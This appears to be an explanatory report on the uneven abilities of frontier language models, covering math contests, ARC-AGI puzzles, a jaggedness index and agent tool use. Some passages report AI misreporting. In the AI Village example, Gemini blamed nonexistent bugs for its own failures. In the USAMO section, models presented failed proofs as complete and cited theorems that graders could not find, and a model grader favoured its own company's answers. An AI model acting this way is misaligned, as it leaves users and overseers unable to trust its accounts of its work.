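# How uneven the abilities of leading language models were in early 2025: reasoning, tool use and social skills

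## What it means for a model's abilities to be uneven

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic first train these models on vast amounts of text, then train them further to hold a conversation, follow instructions, write code and solve problems. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. By early 2025, frontier models could do all of these things, but not equally well. A model could outscore most of the students who qualify for a hard mathematics contest, yet do worse than the average adult on visual puzzles. Researchers had begun to call this "jagged" intelligence. People have used the word to mean several different things, some of which are much easier to establish than others.

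### The models of early 2025

Most of the notable releases between January and April 2025 were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions and coding puzzles, and reward them for correct answers, without having to supply the steps. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies, which looks to people like reasoning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

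OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first of these reasoning models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which set off a broad sell-off in AI stocks because it raised doubts about the cost of OpenAI's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025). On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small, cheap model that it recommended for science, mathematics and coding (OpenAI, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3 in February, and Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, counted it among the reasoning models. On 24 February Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model that could either answer immediately or think at length first, as the user chose.

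GPT-4.5, released on 27 February, was the exception, a chat model that worked without a chain of reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it as the company's largest chat model so far and advertised its greater "EQ", or emotional intelligence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, came out in March. The full o3 followed on 16 April. OpenAI (2025) had trained it to use tools while reasoning, so it could search the web, run Python code, or crop and rotate an image.

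Tool use of this kind matters most for agents, which are models that run in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing from there. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions, is called the scaffold. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner described an example from a website called AI Village, where several models with a scaffold for operating a computer competed to sell merchandise. Gemini sold some, which is impressive, but it also produced a blog post that attributed its troubles to technical bugs, such as an unresponsive "publish" button. In nearly every case, it had simply failed to click in the right place. It is hard to tell from the outside how much of a failure like that is due to the model and how much to the scaffold that passes it the screen, and an agent's score reflects both.

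### Scores, baselines and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A score of 60% on a benchmark means little on its own. Psychologists have the same problem with tests for people. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that they compare each raw score with the scores of a representative sample, called the norm group. The counterpart for AI is the human baseline, which is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

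Even a good baseline does not help if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the weaknesses of language models, describes a clear case in which GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and sharply worse on later ones. Because contamination raises scores on old, public tests but not on new ones, it can produce a peak in a model's profile where there is no special ability. The essay also points out that tests for people rest on the unstated assumption that the test-taker has not memorized large portions of the internet.

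### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The observation is much older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to bring computers to an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. A common explanation of this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is that seeing and walking feel effortless because they evolved over millions of years, while mathematics feels hard because it is recent. If so, the effort people feel is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a machine.

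The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors. As Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts, they randomly assigned 758 management consultants to do realistic work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On product-innovation work, the consultants with GPT-4 were about 25% faster, and human graders rated their output about 32% higher. The other assignment, a brand-strategy case, required consultants to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. On this case, the consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, those with GPT-4 70.6%, and those with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting only 60%. GPT-4 had handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue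 in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong answer.

The original "jagged frontier" separated tasks on which AI improved people's work from similar-looking tasks on which it made that work worse. The experiment measured how well consultants worked with and without GPT-4, not GPT-4's own ability.

On 25 July 2024, Karpathy applied the word "jagged" to the model itself in a short post on "jagged intelligence", a phrase he presented as his own. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the history of the expression, records that Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy happily conceded he might have come across it. Mollick had written about the "jagged frontier" again three weeks earlier, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced. The examples in Karpathy's *Jagged Intelligence* are now dated. A leading model of the time answered wrongly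 when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. ChatGPT-4o counted only two r's in "barrier". Models that could identify thousands of species of dogs and flowers could not tell whether two circles overlap.

Karpathy added that these were successes and failures "by human standards". He also claimed, without giving figures, that much of people's knowledge and problem-solving ability is highly correlated and improves together from birth to adulthood. This claim matters because if human abilities did not go together, nobody would have reason to be surprised that a model does well at some tasks and badly at others.

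Later papers have stretched the word further. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, longer reasoning lowered accuracy, and performance collapsed as problems became more complex. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the term for differences between individual prompts, where a model answers one correctly and a nearly identical one wrongly, with equal confidence. These phenomena are real, but they concern reliability, and a model that was equally erratic in every subject would still have even abilities across subjects.

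People also disagree about whether unevenness will last. Toner thinks it may, partly because of how reasoning models learn. Mathematics and code supply a clear reward signal, while business strategy or planning a child's summer camps do not, so the same training method improves some abilities more than others. Karpathy thought in 2024 that the problems were not fundamental and could be solved with more work, especially on models' knowledge of their own limits. Some early evidence on reasoning models also counts against Toner's view. Researchers at Salesforce built a benchmark, SIMPLE, from easy puzzles that high-school students could solve, and tested successive OpenAI models on it. The models still scored lower on it than on other school-level tests, but scores improved by about 30% with the arrival of reasoning models. This suggests that training on checkable problems had helped with the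 kind of easy question that earlier models got wrong.

### Unevenness, raw scores and differences between companies

Writers often treat three different claims about unevenness as one. The first is that a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from the human pattern on the same tasks. The second is that a model's raw scores differ from one test to another. The third is that different companies' models have different profiles, so that one company's model is relatively better at, say, mathematics and another's at conversation. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

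Raw scores alone can't show whether a model's abilities are uneven, because tests differ in difficulty. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives human averages, collected at Google DeepMind, for two tests. People averaged 6.24 out of 15, or about 42%, on AIME 2025, a contest for strong mathematics students, and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. A model that scored 42% and 64.2% would match the human pattern, even though its raw scores would be 22 points apart. A model that scored 64% on both would be average at the puzzles but about one standard deviation above average at the mathematics.

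The claim about companies also needs its own evidence, some of which comes from developers' stated aims. Anthropic wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and more for the tasks that businesses bring to a model. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as more general-purpose than its own reasoning models, which focused on science and mathematics. These statements describe intentions, which a company can fail to achieve. OpenAI's remark also contrasts two kinds of OpenAI model. If GPT-4.5 and o3-mini had different profiles, a comparison of "OpenAI" with "Anthropic" depends heavily on which OpenAI model one picks.

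Models can all be uneven compared with people and also share the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports something close to such a shared pattern for a group of more recent systems. Their estimated profiles differed in overall level but had broadly the same shape, with language, factual memory and social cognition near the top and the planning of actions near the bottom. That result does not settle whether models shared a pattern in early 2025, but it does show why one should measure the shape of a profile separately from its overall level.

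### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues proposed a way to put a number on unevenness. They start from the human baseline. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means that the model performs one standard deviation above the human average. On some tasks, though, a model may be so far beyond people that its z-score is enormous, and on a task that no human can do at all the formula can return infinity. A single task of this kind would swamp everything else. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-scores: anything above a limit C counts as C, and anything below −C counts as −C. They suggest C = 3, and admit that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. (One could tie it to a human percentile. The best 1% of people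 begin at a z-score of about 2.3, and the best 0.1% at about 3.1.)

The clipped z-scores, side by side, are what they call the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of those z-scores over the N tasks in the profile, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

J measures only how much a model's advantage over people varies across tasks, not how good the model is. It is 0 if the model is better, or worse, than people by the same margin on every task.

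Morris and colleagues worked the example for two Google models.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

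None of these z-scores reaches the limit of 3, so none is clipped. With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the distance is 3.01 and the index is 1.50. For its successor from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, the distance is 1.82 and the index is 0.91. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38. On these two tests, the newer model was both more capable and more even, mainly because it did better on the puzzles.

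Gemini 3 Pro's index of 0.91 should be compared with an ordinary person's index rather than with zero, since no one is equally good at everything. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, and use averages over many people for that reason, but they do not work out how uneven an ordinary person would be on their scale. As a rough estimate, if people's scores on the two tests follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5, the average person has an index of about 0.4, and about 7% of people are at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro. If the two abilities are unrelated in people, the average person's index is about 0.56, and about 20% are at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index of 1.50 would be unusual in either case, since only between 0.3% and 3% of people would be at least that uneven. Karpathy's claim about people matters here because the more closely human abilities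 go together, the more unusual a given index is.

The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is also partly due to the tests' maximum scores. The highest possible score on AIME is 15, which is a z-score of 2.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99, so it had little room to improve in mathematics but a lot on the puzzles, and almost any large improvement would have brought the two z-scores closer together. Because the highest possible z-score on ARC-AGI-1 is 1.57, even a model with perfect marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, which is higher than the average person's in the calculation with a correlation of 0.5.

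### What the index leaves open

Someone has to choose the tasks that go into the formula. Morris and colleagues present their two tests only as an illustration. For a serious profile, they discuss three sources of tasks: the categories that psychologists use for human cognition, practical skills such as writing and coding, and the tasks for which people actually use AI. Cognitive categories are manageable because there are only around ten to twenty of them, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) later proposed a profile of ten. However, an employer may not learn much about performance in any real job from a high score on "reasoning". Practical skills are easier to interpret, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them, and any short selection could be criticized as arbitrary.

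The choice of tasks affects the index even when the model stays the same. If the example included a second mathematics contest on which Gemini 2.5 Pro again had a z-score of 1.99, the index would fall from 1.50 to 1.42. If the added task instead gave the model a z-score midway between its two existing ones, the index would fall to 1.23. Someone could therefore make a model look much more even by choosing which tasks to include.

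The choice of people matters at least as much, and the worked example uses two different kinds. The AIME average comes from students who sat the exam, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts because they had to qualify by doing well in an earlier contest, while the puzzle average comes from non-experts. A z-score of 1.99 on the AIME therefore means far better than most strong young mathematicians, and −1.02 on the puzzles means worse than most ordinary people. The index subtracts one score from the other as if they were on the same scale.

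The index of 1.50 seems to understate how uneven Gemini 2.5 Pro was on these two tests, because using comparable groups of people for both would probably raise it. If a sample of ordinary adults took AIME, their average would presumably be close to zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would very likely hit the limit of 3, and the index would be about 2.0. If the mathematics sample stayed expert and equally select people took the puzzles, the model would probably fall further behind on the puzzles, and the index would again go up. This is only a guess until somebody gives both tests to the same people.

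Morris and colleagues compare a model without tools with people without aids. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because in practice both use calculators, search engines and code. With access to Python, o3 answered 98.4% of the AIME 2025 questions correctly. OpenAI warned against comparing such results with the scores of models without tools, since a computer makes the exam considerably easier. A computer would also help students, and the human average of 6.24 comes from students who were not allowed one. A profile of a model with tools should therefore use people with tools as its baseline. Morris and colleagues think such profiles would be worth having, particularly for users, because they work with a product that includes an interface and a set of tools, never with the model alone. Someone who is bad at prompting may find weaknesses in that product that no benchmark measures.

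## Contest mathematics, written proofs and abstract puzzles

Three tests from February and March 2025 gave very different results for largely the same group of reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics contest in which only the final number counts, the best models did about as well as the strongest students. On the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs, most of the models scored below 5%. On ARC-AGI-2, a new set of puzzles with colored grids, no model scored more than about 4%, while ordinary people averaged 60%.

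### AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 problems and comes in two versions each year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark the exam by exact match, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so luck is very unlikely to produce a high score. But the exam doesn't require any justification, so someone who spots a pattern in the first few cases and correctly assumes that it continues will get full marks for the problem without proving it.

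In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics contests as soon as possible after each contest, to avoid contamination. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), they tested 30 models on four contests between January and May 2025. Each model answered every problem four times, and its score was the average.

On AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5%, against 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants. The difference is too small to mean much. The model answered each of the 30 problems in the exam's two versions four times and got 105 of 120 answers right, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way. The margin is probably wider, because four answers to the same problem are not independent. Still, the model was level with the top 1% of a strong field. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 95.0%, leaving little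 room to measure further improvement on this exam.

Contamination is a concern here. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of it in most leading models' results on the 2024 exam. The 2025 problems were new in February, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March, when the answers were already public. On other contests with numerical answers, the model scored 90.0% on Brown University's contest and 82.5% on the Harvard-MIT tournament, but only 58.1% on CMIMC, a contest at Carnegie Mellon University. The top 1% of students averaged 66.8% on the Harvard-MIT tournament.

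### Full proofs

AIME is a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems over two days. Most of the 2025 problems ask for a proof of a given statement, and full marks require a detailed argument. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to reasoning models within hours of the problems' release. They told the models that human judges would grade the answers and that answers missing important steps would lose marks. Each model attempted each problem four times.

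All four graders had either competed for their countries at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of national team selection. Two of them graded each solution independently, out of seven points, with partial credit for real progress. The USAMO publishes no official marking scheme, so the team wrote one, drawing on solutions from a contest mathematics forum after the graders had checked them. The graders also practiced on three problems from 2024. They did not know which of the first six models had written each solution. Petrov and colleagues later added five more models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and this second round was not fully anonymous.

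The table gives each model's average total out of 42. The last two columns are from a separate experiment, in which Petrov and colleagues had models do the grading and gave them the marking scheme and a correct solution.

| Model | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
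| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

Nearly all the points came from problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. No model averaged one point out of seven or more on any of the other four problems. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks, an attempt by Grok 3 at problem 1. The results clearly separate the top four models from the rest, but six problems are too few to rank the models within either group.

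The graders also recorded the first serious mistake in each solution, and flawed logic was the most common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once proved a claim for one value of an index and then treated it as true for all values. o3-mini often skipped an essential step by labeling it "trivial". Several models checked small cases and asserted, without proof, that the pattern held in general, a habit that can produce correct answers on AIME. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck, it tended to cite theorems that the graders could not find. Most models also tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts.

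Calculation was much less of a problem. Nine of the 44 attempts at problem 4, a geometry question, were correct, and all nine used long algebra without any of the geometric insights that would have shortened the work.

Perhaps the most worrying finding is that the models almost always presented their solutions as complete, even when they had failed. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The only notable exceptions among the models' attempts were two by o3 at problem 2. A user who could not check the proofs would have had no way to tell which were correct.

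### Why the two scores differ so much

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 points on the olympiad, 24.5% of the maximum, compared with 87.5% on AIME. Contamination could have raised the AIME score and may explain some of this gap, but it can't explain most of it. Even on CMIMC, where the model had its lowest score of the four contests with numerical answers, it scored more than twice as high as on the olympiad. Three of the top four models on the olympiad also came out after its problems were public, so any contamination would have made them look better at proofs than they were.

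If o3-mini had done the grading, its own total would have risen from 0.9 to 19.5, and QwQ-32B, which the human graders put near the bottom, would have come first. o4-mini's grades were much closer to the human ones, but it favored solutions from OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3% more points. An evaluation that used models as graders to save money could therefore have missed most of the failure. The discrepancy gives little reason to doubt the human scores, because Petrov and colleagues found that the extra points were often given for wrong or unjustified reasoning.

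A better objection is that the olympiad is harder than AIME. Students have to do well on AIME to get into it, and they too score lower there. *Proof or Bluff?* gives no human scores, so we can't tell from its results whether the models' raw scores, which fell from 87.5% to 24.5%, dropped more than a strong student's would. Without that comparison, the drop isn't yet evidence of uneven abilities.

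Two of the six problems require an answer as well as a proof, which helps to separate difficulty from proof-writing. Problem 3 is to determine which player has a winning strategy in a game. Most models named the wrong player, so they would have failed even if only the answer had counted. Problem 5 is to find the whole numbers k for which a certain expression is always an integer. In one attempt, QwQ-32B correctly worked out that the answer is all even numbers, but it earned nothing for the proof. It then put only the number 2 in its final answer box, apparently because it had learned in training to end every problem with a single boxed answer. It seems both that the problems were harder and that the models were worse at justifying an answer than at finding one.

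### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

This weakness did not last long, although the first evidence of improvement was mixed. The top models in *MathArena* scored slightly below 40% on the July 2025 IMO. That same month, Google announced that an advanced version of Gemini, using a mode called Deep Think, had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the contest. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites both that announcement and a paper titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. If the title is right, a model that earned about a quarter of the marks on the USAMO in spring could win gold at a comparable contest in summer, which would mean that much of the gap was due to how people ran the model.

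By late 2026 the comparison with high-school students was out of date. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds ("blow up") under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves the credit. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

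In March 2025 the typical failure was a confidently worded proof with a gap in it, and people had to read every line to find the gap. The proof checker Lean rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the text around it. A model that can write in Lean can therefore detect a failed proof and try again, whereas the models on the olympiad had no such check.

A proof of one famous conjecture settles the question, raised by *Proof or Bluff?*, of whether models of this general kind could produce long, rigorous arguments at all. It doesn't measure how often a model succeeds, and Claude had help. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

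### Puzzles that people find easy

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 as a set of puzzles that, unlike contest mathematics, need no schooling and that nobody can prepare for, since each follows its own rule. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the solver usually gets two to five examples, each with an input grid and an output grid. The solver must work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors.

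Geometor's *002 • History* reproduces an example from one of the simplest puzzles, with the colors written as numbers. The input is a seven-by-seven grid of zeros, except for two small L-shapes, each made of three 8s. The output is the same grid with two 1s added. Each L fills three cells of a two-by-two square, and a 1 goes in the missing corner. That corner is to the right of the top cell in the first L and to the left of the bottom cell in the second, so a rule of putting a 1 to the right of the top 8 would fit only the first. A solver who has seen the missing-corner rule can complete any new grid of L-shapes in seconds.

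The answer must be right in every cell, and the solver has two attempts. The puzzles are originally lists of whole numbers, according to ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the test. People see them as colored squares on a screen, while models work from the numbers. A person who had to find the L-shapes in a string of digits would probably do worse.

The test remained difficult for AI systems for five years, and GPT-4o scored 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI let the foundation test a preview of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview solved 75.7% of a hidden set of 100 puzzles when it made six attempts per puzzle internally, and 87.5% when it made 1,024. With 1,024 attempts, it generated about 57 million tokens (pieces of words) per puzzle.

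Chollet and colleagues estimate that the cheaper setting cost $200 per puzzle and the more expensive one $20,000. ARC Prize later recalculated these figures using the price of a released model, o3-pro, and got $26 and $4,560. Paying a person to do the same work costs about $5 per puzzle.

The average person in the human sample solved 64.2% of the public puzzles, which tend to be easier than the hidden ones. The o3 preview did much better on the same set, solving 82.8% and 91.5% at the two settings. But at least two people in the sample had solved 98% of the puzzles, and ARC Prize judged that some of the puzzles the preview failed even with 1,024 attempts were straightforward for humans.

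OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The puzzles are meant for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without it and could not say how much it had helped. ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* reports that OpenAI confirmed the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. The released version solved 53% at its medium setting.

### ARC-AGI-2 and its human baseline

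ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. One of its puzzles shows several shapes with holes and a key of small colored rectangles that also have holes. The solver has to count the holes in each shape, find the rectangle with the same number, and give the shape that rectangle's color. The rectangles are symbols that have meaning only within this puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, at launch, at least two people had solved this puzzle but no leading reasoning model had.

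The next table shows six models' scores on ARC-AGI and the olympiad. The ARC-AGI figures are from Chollet and colleagues (May 2025), except those for DeepSeek R1 and the human average, which are from the launch in March.

| | USAMO 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.7% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini | 19.0% | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 (original) | 4.8% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.6% | 21.2% | 0.9% |
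| o1-pro | 2.9% | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini | 2.1% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Human average | no figure | 64.2% | 60% |

The settings differ between the tests. Petrov and colleagues ran OpenAI's models at their highest setting, whereas most of the ARC-AGI runs used a medium or low one, and Claude was allowed far less thinking on the puzzles than on the proofs. The scores in the last column are too low to rank the models. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise, and o3-mini, for example, scored 0.0% in March and 3.0% in May. Every company's model failed on these newer puzzles, although the companies' results differed on the older ones.

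The ARC-AGI puzzles are better evidence of an uneven profile than the olympiad because they have a human baseline. ARC Prize estimated that the o3 preview, at its cheaper setting, would score about 4% on the new puzzles, down from 75.7% on the old ones. The human average hardly changed, from 64.2% to 60%, and ARC Prize described the new puzzles as about as easy for people as the old ones. That seems fair for accuracy, but people took about 300 seconds per puzzle in the second version, up from about 30 in the first, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet and colleagues give a lower average for the second version, 2.7 minutes, which is still more than five times as long. The models may have failed partly because the new puzzles take more work.

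The human figures come from 407 volunteers, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. Their scores had no clear relationship to their occupation or their experience with mathematics or programming, which supports the claim that the puzzles need no special knowledge.

ARC Prize also reported a human score of 100%, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. No individual is known to have solved them all. The score was bound to be 100% because the team dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved.

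The ARC-AGI-2 team also chose puzzles that were hard for machines. They removed puzzles that a program could solve by brute-force search and wrote new ones around weaknesses they had found in reasoning models. This is a reasonable way to find out what models can't do, but a test that keeps puzzles people can solve and concentrates on those models can't will show a large gap almost by design. ARC-AGI-2 showed that reasoning models had a serious weakness in early 2025, but not how much of reasoning that weakness affected.

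### The gap closes and opens again

On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the gap of early 2025 has closed. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 competition, which required teams to work offline on a small computing budget, reached 24% by November of that year. Models without those limits scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2, which also scored 98.5% on the original puzzles, at 95.8% in November. Outside the large companies, Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22% with an open model on four modest graphics processors. In this system, several agents write and test small programs that carry out a guessed rule, and another agent then revises the answers.

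ARC Prize had already replaced them with ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goal (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A player has to try actions, see what happens, and work out what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are new to the game, so a model that wins by long trial and error scores badly. The best verified score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.51% (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). In July it was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, far above the average person, so the earlier pattern of uneven results had returned.

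People's lead over models on ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in September and needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still learn from fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games, and acknowledged that it had been wrong.

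However, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one scaffold and 62.7% with another. The standard scaffold, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies on equal terms, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Zeng and colleagues found an even larger effect on the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33%, and 95.35% with a scaffold that had it write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happened. The higher score also includes a second, longer run on games where the first went badly.

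For a comparison with people, 99.9% is probably the fairer figure. The people in ARC Prize's sample remembered their reasoning from one move to the next without having to write it down, whereas a model in the standard scaffold loses its reasoning after each move. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a truly general system should succeed with the standard scaffold. The scaffold in which a model writes and runs its own programs makes for a less fair comparison, since the human players had no computer to program.

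Some of the unevenness also remains in models below the few strongest. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 show the same steep drop. Companies' models therefore differ more on ARC-AGI-3 than they did on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025, when all of them failed, although the scaffolds may account for some of the difference.

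Each new version has started with scores near zero, and the time until models caught up with people has fallen from five years to less than fifteen months and then to less than six. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and models can't, so a low score on a new version is expected and doesn't show that models have become more uneven. How hard such tasks are to find is more informative. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", the ability to come up with genuinely new ideas. Most people don't find that easy either, so if the fourth version does measure invention, a low score may no longer mean that a model fails at something an ordinary person can do.

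## Simulated customer service, office work and computer control

In spring 2025, the best model completed 30% of the tasks in a simulated software company. The best agent completed 38% of a set of desktop computer tasks, while students averaged 72%. Models did better at simulated customer service, but they often failed a request they had handled correctly on another attempt. By late 2026, models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, but their ordinary office work still contained mistakes that would lead an employer to send it back.

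### How a model uses tools

A language model only produces text, so the scaffold has to turn some of that text into actions. It first gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and the information it needs. An online shop's list might include a customer search that accepts a name, an email address or a loyalty tier. To use the tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format, for example a search for customers in the "gold" tier. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final reply. Controlling a desktop works the same way, except that the tools are a mouse and keyboard and the result is often a new screenshot.

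Long tasks are hard for agents partly because errors compound. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being right and the agent never repairs an error, a 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with single steps.

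In practice, agents fix some of their errors. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked up a customer using an email address it had made up. When the search failed, the model tried again with other details. If an agent fixed half of its errors, the 5% error rate per step would in effect fall to 2.5%, and a 20-step task would succeed 60% of the time.

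The steps aren't independent either. An agent that can't close a pop-up window will fail at everything that requires the page behind it, and it will probably get stuck in the same place on the next attempt. The 36% figure therefore illustrates well why long tasks are hard, but it doesn't reliably predict how any particular agent will perform.

### Serving a simulated customer

*τ-bench*, also written tau-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), tests whether an agent can serve customers while following a company's written rules. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

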